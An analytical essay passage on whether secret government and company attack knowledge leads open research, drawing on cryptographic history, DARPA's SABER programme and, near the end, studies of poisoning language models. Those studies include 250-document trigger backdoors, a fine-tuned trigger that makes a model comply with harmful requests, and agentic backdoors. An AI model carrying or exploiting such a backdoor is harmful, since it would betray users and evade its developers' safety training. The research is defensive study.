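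A defense against any of these attacks would also block the attack's good uses. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) asks researchers to consider the benefits of adversarial examples and the effects of machine learning on civil liberties. Albert and colleagues describe how an arms race could make surveillance worse. In their example, protesters wear masks, and the police train a model to see past them. The protesters switch to patterned clothing and then to printed eyeglasses, and the police turn to scanning irises or recognizing people by their walk.

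It is doubtful that attacks would protect people well. Wei and colleagues' stickers hid a person from a commercial face recognition service less than half the time. A protester usually cannot query the police's system, and a single recognized frame may be enough for an arrest. Altered photographs avoid the problems of printing and lighting, but the police can keep them and try again years later with a better model. Protesters who trusted the method too much could be in more danger than if they had covered their faces or posted no pictures.

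Albert and colleagues want companies to refuse to help customers protect a system against attack when doing so would endanger human rights. They also suggest that security toolkits should record how people use them, or switch themselves off when someone misuses them. They admit that voluntary measures have done little to stop governments from abusing commercial spyware. Such measures are even harder to enforce with free tools. For example, anyone who downloads the source code of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox could delete a feature that recorded its use.

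## Whether secret attack knowledge is ahead of the open literature

Publishing an attack may give it to intelligence agencies, but if they found it years earlier, the paper mostly helps everyone else catch up. Anyone weighing the risks of openness therefore needs some idea of how much secret programs know that open researchers do not.

Whether secret attack knowledge is ahead depends on the kind of knowledge. General methods, such as the fast gradient sign method, work on many models. Target knowledge covers a single system, such as the weights of the detector in a certain drone or how often the drone's owner retrains it. Field results show how an attack performed outside the laboratory. A secret program could be years ahead in general methods and know almost nothing about how they work in the field, or the reverse.

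### Particular targets

Secret knowledge of particular military systems is almost certainly far ahead of the open literature, which contains hardly any information about them. The developers of a military model have its weights, training images and test reports, and American rules keep most of that from the public. An intelligence service can learn similar things about an opponent's system by taking apart a captured drone or breaking into a contractor's network. University researchers rarely obtain captured drones and cannot legally break into networks.

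Such knowledge can matter more than a new method, as the spy malware Flame showed in 2012. Flame spread by posing as a Windows update. Windows checks updates for a valid digital signature, so the attackers needed a signing certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft. To get one, they exploited MD5, a function that condenses a file into a short fingerprint. In a collision attack on MD5, the attacker builds two files with the same fingerprint, persuades someone to sign the harmless one and moves the signature to the other.

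Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at the Dutch research institute CWI, had helped invent the kind of collision attack that Flame's developers used. His group described it in 2007 and released the code in June 2009, believing that companies had stopped using MD5 for such signatures. Microsoft had overlooked one licensing service, which Flame's developers exploited in February 2010. According to Stevens, any knowledgeable attacker could have done the same from June 2009. Flame's developers had also created their own version of the collision attack, which open researchers had never seen. They could have succeeded without this new version, but they still needed to find the overlooked licensing service.

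Someone who learned that a military drone's detector was a lightly retrained copy of a public model could run published attacks on the public model and expect many of them to work on the drone's detector too.

### Results from the field

Open researchers have few field results, and official American statements suggest that the Pentagon did not have many either. In the March 2025 call for proposals for SABER, Bastian's program, DARPA wrote that there was "no well-developed capability" for testing deployed military AI against attacks in realistic conditions. The Pentagon had well-established procedures for testing ordinary cybersecurity, but for AI it lacked both tools for attacking a system by many routes and worked examples of how to do so. DARPA had also asked outsiders what tools already existed.

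*Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020) fits this account. It describes an American working group on attacks against defense and intelligence AI, and it classifies most of the field's challenges as ongoing research topics.

These statements are fairly good evidence that in 2025 the Pentagon had not systematically tested the AI it had fielded. DARPA had a reason to stress this gap because it was justifying a new program, but it was also admitting to other countries that the Pentagon did not know how vulnerable its vehicles were.

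The statements are much weaker evidence about attacks on foreign systems. An office that attacks another country's drones may not have tested American ones. Officials who knew about a secret capability could not have mentioned it in a public document, and the staff of one program may not know what another is doing.

DARPA encouraged SABER's bidders to mention experience with techniques classified above SECRET, and allowed proposals to be classified above SECRET for that purpose, so some secret techniques evidently exist. SABER itself would not test them. They may have nothing to do with adversarial examples, because SABER also covers hacking and electronic warfare, which have long had secret methods, and DARPA did not say which kind it meant. SABER's documents therefore cannot show what programs above its secrecy level have found.

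Before SABER, secret field results were probably scarce, at least on the American side. Armies that have fought with AI-enabled drones have had more chances to see them fail, but when a detector misses a tank in combat, it is hard to tell whether a deliberate pattern, mud or bad light was responsible. Controlled exercises can separate those causes, so SABER is likely to give secret research a lead over the open literature in field results, and DARPA may never publish the measurements. DARPA listed US Cyber Command, which conducts military hacking, and the Pentagon's office for operational testing among the organizations it wanted to take over the program's output.

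### Differential cryptanalysis

General attack methods are the hardest to judge, because outsiders cannot tell whether better secret ones exist. Cryptography, the science of making and breaking ciphers, is the best comparison. Governments studied it in secret for decades, a large open field developed alongside them, and enough documents have since become public to compare when each made its discoveries.

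Academics faced the same uncertainty about ciphers. Blaze (2008), in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, recalled that in the 1980s and 1990s academics could not tell whether the NSA was a strong research center slightly ahead of them or a mathematical superpower that could break every public cipher. They had only occasional technical hints, some of them conflicting.

One of those hints came from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that an IBM team developed around 1974 and the US government adopted as a national standard in 1977. DES scrambles a 64-bit message in 16 rounds with a secret 56-bit key. Each round combines message bits with key bits using XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match, and then passes the result through lookup tables called S-boxes.

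Differential cryptanalysis is an attack that uses pairs of messages with a chosen difference between them. Let m and m′ be the two messages and k the key bits. Then:

*(m XOR k) XOR (m′ XOR k) = m XOR m′*

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference entering an S-box without knowing the key. The S-boxes produce some output differences more often than others. For one input difference in one of DES's S-boxes, 8 of the 32 input pairs produce the same output difference, whereas an even distribution would give 2 pairs for each of the 16 possible output differences. An attacker can follow the most likely differences from round to round, collect message pairs that behave as predicted, and deduce key bits from them.

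Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew the attack by 1974 and designed the S-boxes to resist it. Even the best published version needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, all encrypted by a machine that holds the key. IBM published the cipher but, after discussions with the NSA, kept the reasons for its design secret because they would have revealed a powerful technique and weakened an American advantage.

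Open researchers found the attack gradually. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against a Japanese cipher, FEAL, in 1988. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon followed with papers on DES itself. A late addition to their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, notes that Coppersmith had just revealed his team's earlier knowledge. The secret lead was 14 years if den Boer's work counts as the open discovery and 16 if Murphy's does. The NSA's lead may have been longer, but the agency has not said when it first learned of the attack.

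Secret expertise both strengthened and weakened DES. Its unexplained S-boxes contained a hidden defense, though outsiders suspected for years that they hid a weakness. But declassified documents cited by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) show that the NSA also wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. Each lost bit halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so the compromise made exhaustive search 256 times easier.

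### Public-key cryptography

Ordinary ciphers require the two sides to share a secret key in advance. In public-key cryptography, a recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt messages and keeps another key private for reading them. James Ellis of Britain's GCHQ began thinking about the problem of sharing keys in the 1960s, when armed forces were struggling to manage huge quantities of secret keys.

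Ellis writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that a wartime Bell Telephone report gave him the idea of encryption without a shared secret. The report proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards, so that an eavesdropper would hear only noise. In January 1970 Ellis showed that such encryption was possible in principle, using lookup tables far too large to build.

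His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting the message requires the two primes, which are very hard to recover from the product. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) independently found essentially the same method, now called RSA, in 1977. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, worked out how two people can agree on a secret key over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published that method in November 1976. GCHQ did not officially disclose its work until 1997, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

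The table compares the earliest dates given for secret and open work.

| Discovery | Secret work | Open work | Secret lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 (IBM) | 1988 to 1990 | 14 to 16 years |
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 (GCHQ) | June 1976 | 6.4 years |
| Encryption based on multiplying primes | November 1973 (GCHQ) | April 1977 | 3.4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | August 1976 (GCHQ) | November 1976 | 3 months |
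| Encryption based on the knapsack problem | None | October 1977 | None |
| Flame's version of the collision attack | February 2010 or earlier | June 2012 | At least 2.3 years |

GCHQ's lead shrank from more than six years on the basic idea to a few months on the key exchange. The second figure is based on the date of an internal report, and Ellis says that Williamson had thought of the method much earlier. Open researchers were first with the knapsack method, which hides a message in a hard puzzle about sums of numbers. Ellis admits this but adds that such schemes proved weak.

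The table may overstate a typical lead, because outsiders can compare dates only for disclosed discoveries, and an agency has more reason to disclose work in which it came first. Discoveries that are still secret could bias the comparison the other way. At a conference in 2010, Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, said that he had looked through hundreds of titles, including recently declassified articles from NSA journals, and found no significant research on public-key methods. *Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA* (Waters, 2010) reports that Brian Snow, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive side, answered that people who invent things in parallel do not always use the same terminology.

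Snow was nonetheless sure that the agency was ahead. "We read what you publish, but we do not publish what we study," he told the academics. He put the average lead at "a small handful of years" and said he was speaking only for himself. IT World Canada's *Former NSA tech chief* reports that he acknowledged the agency had lost ground to universities and companies over 20 years. Flame's margin of two to three years fits his estimate, although nobody has publicly established that the NSA made Flame.

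### Reviewing papers before publication

The NSA tried to protect its lead in cryptography by asking academics to show it their papers before they published them. The dispute over publication began in 1977, when an NSA employee wrote to warn an engineering society that its cryptography papers might break arms export law. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, later said the employee had acted alone. But an internal NSA history shows that the agency regarded Diffie and Hellman's method as classified, even though it accepted that they had found it without access to secrets.

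Starting in 1980, a group of academics and the NSA's lawyer worked out a compromise. Authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and the NSA could suggest changes or delays, which authors were free to ignore. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found only two with implications for national security, according to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. It settled both to everyone's satisfaction. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper could slip through, and that the risk would grow as more researchers entered the field.

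An agency also finds it hard to steer open research without revealing what it knows. Hellman had offered to avoid sensitive subjects, but NSA staff would not tell him which ones. The NSA also approved the grant application that funded RSA, because the wording was too general for its reviewers to spot the threat.

The voluntary review lasted about a decade and then, in Inman's words, "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage was smaller than he had feared, because people outside governments were slow to adopt strong encryption. Asked what he would do differently, he said he would have cared more about how quickly the new methods could protect companies as well as the government.

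A similar review of attacks on machine learning would be unworkable because of the number of papers alone. In 1982 cryptography had a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, or roughly 3,000 a year. That is over 30 times as many, and the authors are in many countries. A government might still keep its own discoveries secret, but it could not delay the publication of other people's for long.

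### Who has the data, people and computers

Secret cryptography had enormous resources. When Hellman began his research, colleagues told him that he was wasting his time because the NSA had a massive budget and decades of experience. That advantage remained in 2013, when Schneier's *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis* cited a leaked budget summary that put the Pentagon's cryptologic program at 35,000 people and $11 billion a year, including $440 million for research. Schneier thought the program probably outspent the rest of the world.

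The three public SABER contracts total $12.6 million. Secret budgets for counter-AI may be far larger, but outsiders have no figures for them. Even a large secret program would be working alongside an already well-established open field. In the early days of open cryptography, governments were almost the only customers for encryption equipment. Machine learning, by contrast, developed in universities and companies that published most of their early results. Even DARPA's GARD program relied on published attacks.

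Armed forces have better data on some problems, such as pictures of military vehicles from many sensors. They also have captured equipment and legal authority to break into foreign networks. Companies have the largest models, the computers to train them and records of how millions of people try to misuse them. Universities have many of the researchers but depend on public data and models.

These differences suggest that secret methods are most likely to exist for problems that academics neglect or cannot legally study. In its 2023 workshop report, CSET put adversarial machine learning at less than 1% of academic AI research by some counts, and warned that most of it covered a few kinds of attack that might not be realistic. Diffie said of cryptography in 2010 that intercepting real communications raises a whole range of problems that academics cannot study because interception is illegal.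 Hacking into a live military network to corrupt a model's training data is an obvious equivalent. DARPA noted in the SABER call that combinations of hacking and attacks on AI had received little study.

For adversarial examples against image classifiers, a secret lead of 14 years seems very unlikely. Thousands of researchers are looking for these attacks, and different groups have repeatedly found similar ones independently. The attacks would also be hard to hide in use, because anyone with a camera can see a pattern printed on a truck, whereas an agency can read enemy messages for decades without revealing how. A lead in combining hacking, jamming and attacks on AI is more plausible, since those methods leave less for outsiders to see. No public document gives the dates needed to estimate how long such a lead might be.

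### Secrets held by companies

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they could hold important attack knowledge that the public did not have. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exact discovery dates. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for cryptography that resists quantum computers, and both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

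*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) described the joint statement as rare. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the statement came after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled financial markets.

Like IBM with differential cryptanalysis, Anthropic and OpenAI knew of an attack, consulted the government and withheld the details. IBM's team stayed silent for nearly 20 years, but Anthropic and OpenAI announced within months of finding the weaknesses that they existed. Outsiders cannot calculate how far ahead the companies are, because the companies have not given the dates. The lead may not last long, since the two companies found the weaknesses separately and a third with a similar model could do the same. The companies also pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research.

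In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, so the company seems to have followed much the same rule as defense research, where a finding becomes more sensitive when it applies to a fielded system.

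These weaknesses show that a company can find an important attack before its government does, or at least without knowing whether its government has it. They are weaknesses in ciphers, so they are not direct evidence of secret attacks on machine learning. Companies also have private programs for attacking language models, and the Google DeepMind study of prompt injection found that outsiders often have nothing comparable to run.

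The gap could widen if companies' strongest unreleased models become the best tools for finding attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. If they applied similar limits to attacks on AI models, outside researchers would lose a tool that company researchers might keep. Neither company has announced such a limit.

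Once the world has moved to new cryptographic standards, Anthropic and OpenAI can publish weaknesses in the old ones with little risk. Owners of machine learning models have no equivalent standard to move to, so a company that withholds an attack on those models has no obvious date for publishing it.

### How few documents can plant a backdoor

AI safety researchers rely heavily on open work about jailbreaks, poisoning and backdoors in language models. SABER's secrets would probably matter little to them, because the program excludes language models, and a method for hiding a truck from a thermal camera is little help in making a chatbot misbehave. DARPA told a bidder that experience of attacking language models might have "some relevance" to SABER, so useful ideas may pass more readily from language model research to military work than the other way.

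Poisoning is the clearest example of an attack on language models that a government or criminal group could carry out unnoticed. Developers train these models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in a later experiment.

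Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to poison a model. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each setup three times with each of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for 72 models in all.

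Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant visible damage. At the end of training, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

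The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models learned the backdoor just as well, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Within this range, then, collecting more training data does not make the attack harder.

Souly and colleagues then checked whether the result held for other backdoors. They continued training a public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. They also planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and refuse dangerous requests. The model then complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present but still refused them otherwise.

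The experiments had limits. A backdoor that produces gibberish is a nuisance, but a useful one would have to do something more specific. Leading models are also larger than the ones in the study. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, but they had too few cases to say why.

### Newer work on poisoning

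Later researchers have looked for the conditions under which the result holds. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the scaling exponents, which describe how the effect of poison changes as models and datasets grow, differ between training regimes. If this is right, 250 documents may not be enough for every model. The paper's experiments set the amount of poison as a share of all tokens instead of a number of documents, and used both gibberish and a switch into French.

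Another uncertainty is whether text planted on a web page will reach a trained model. Earlier work concentrated on sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern training collection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) instead studies ordinary sites that let outsiders add content. It follows planted text through four stages: an attacker puts it on many pages, a crawler collects it, it survives the developer's filtering, and the trained model reproduces it for a user. A document lost at any stage does no harm, so an attacker may need to plant many more than 250 documents.

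Language models increasingly act as agents, which run programs or use websites for their users. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether poisoned data planted on the web can survive all later training stages and make such an agent take a harmful action. Most earlier studies measured only what a chatbot wrote. Poisoning a later training stage also works, but it requires access that an ordinary web user does not have.

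All these studies are public, and a secret program could use them as easily as anyone. Outsiders do not know which documents a company's filters remove when it trains a leading model, and even the company does not know the trigger for a backdoor that someone else has planted. For AI safety, the most dangerous secret may therefore be a single trigger phrase and the name of the model that responds to it. Testers can look for such phrases, but TrojAI's experience with unreliable backdoors suggests they could easily miss one.

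Real poisoned examples would greatly help defenders. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares each training picture with a small set that experts have already checked, including a few known to be poisoned. In every test of attacks that use no trigger, including the Poison Frogs method, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures in a standard set of small photographs. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time, and the defender discarded less than 2% of the data. People do much worse at this task; in an earlier study the paper cites, 48 professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisoned pictures whose labels were correct.

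An agency or company that had caught a real poisoning attack would have the examples that such a defense needs. It could help the owners of other models trained on the same data by sharing a handful of them. Han and colleagues took their checked examples from the same poisoned collection they were cleaning, so examples from one attack may not help much against a different one.

Testing a defense against attackers who know its design, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, protects it against stolen information but not against a method the testers have never thought of. Schneier points out that differential cryptanalysis broke various academic and commercial ciphers that their users had thought secure, while DES held up well because its designers already knew about the attack.
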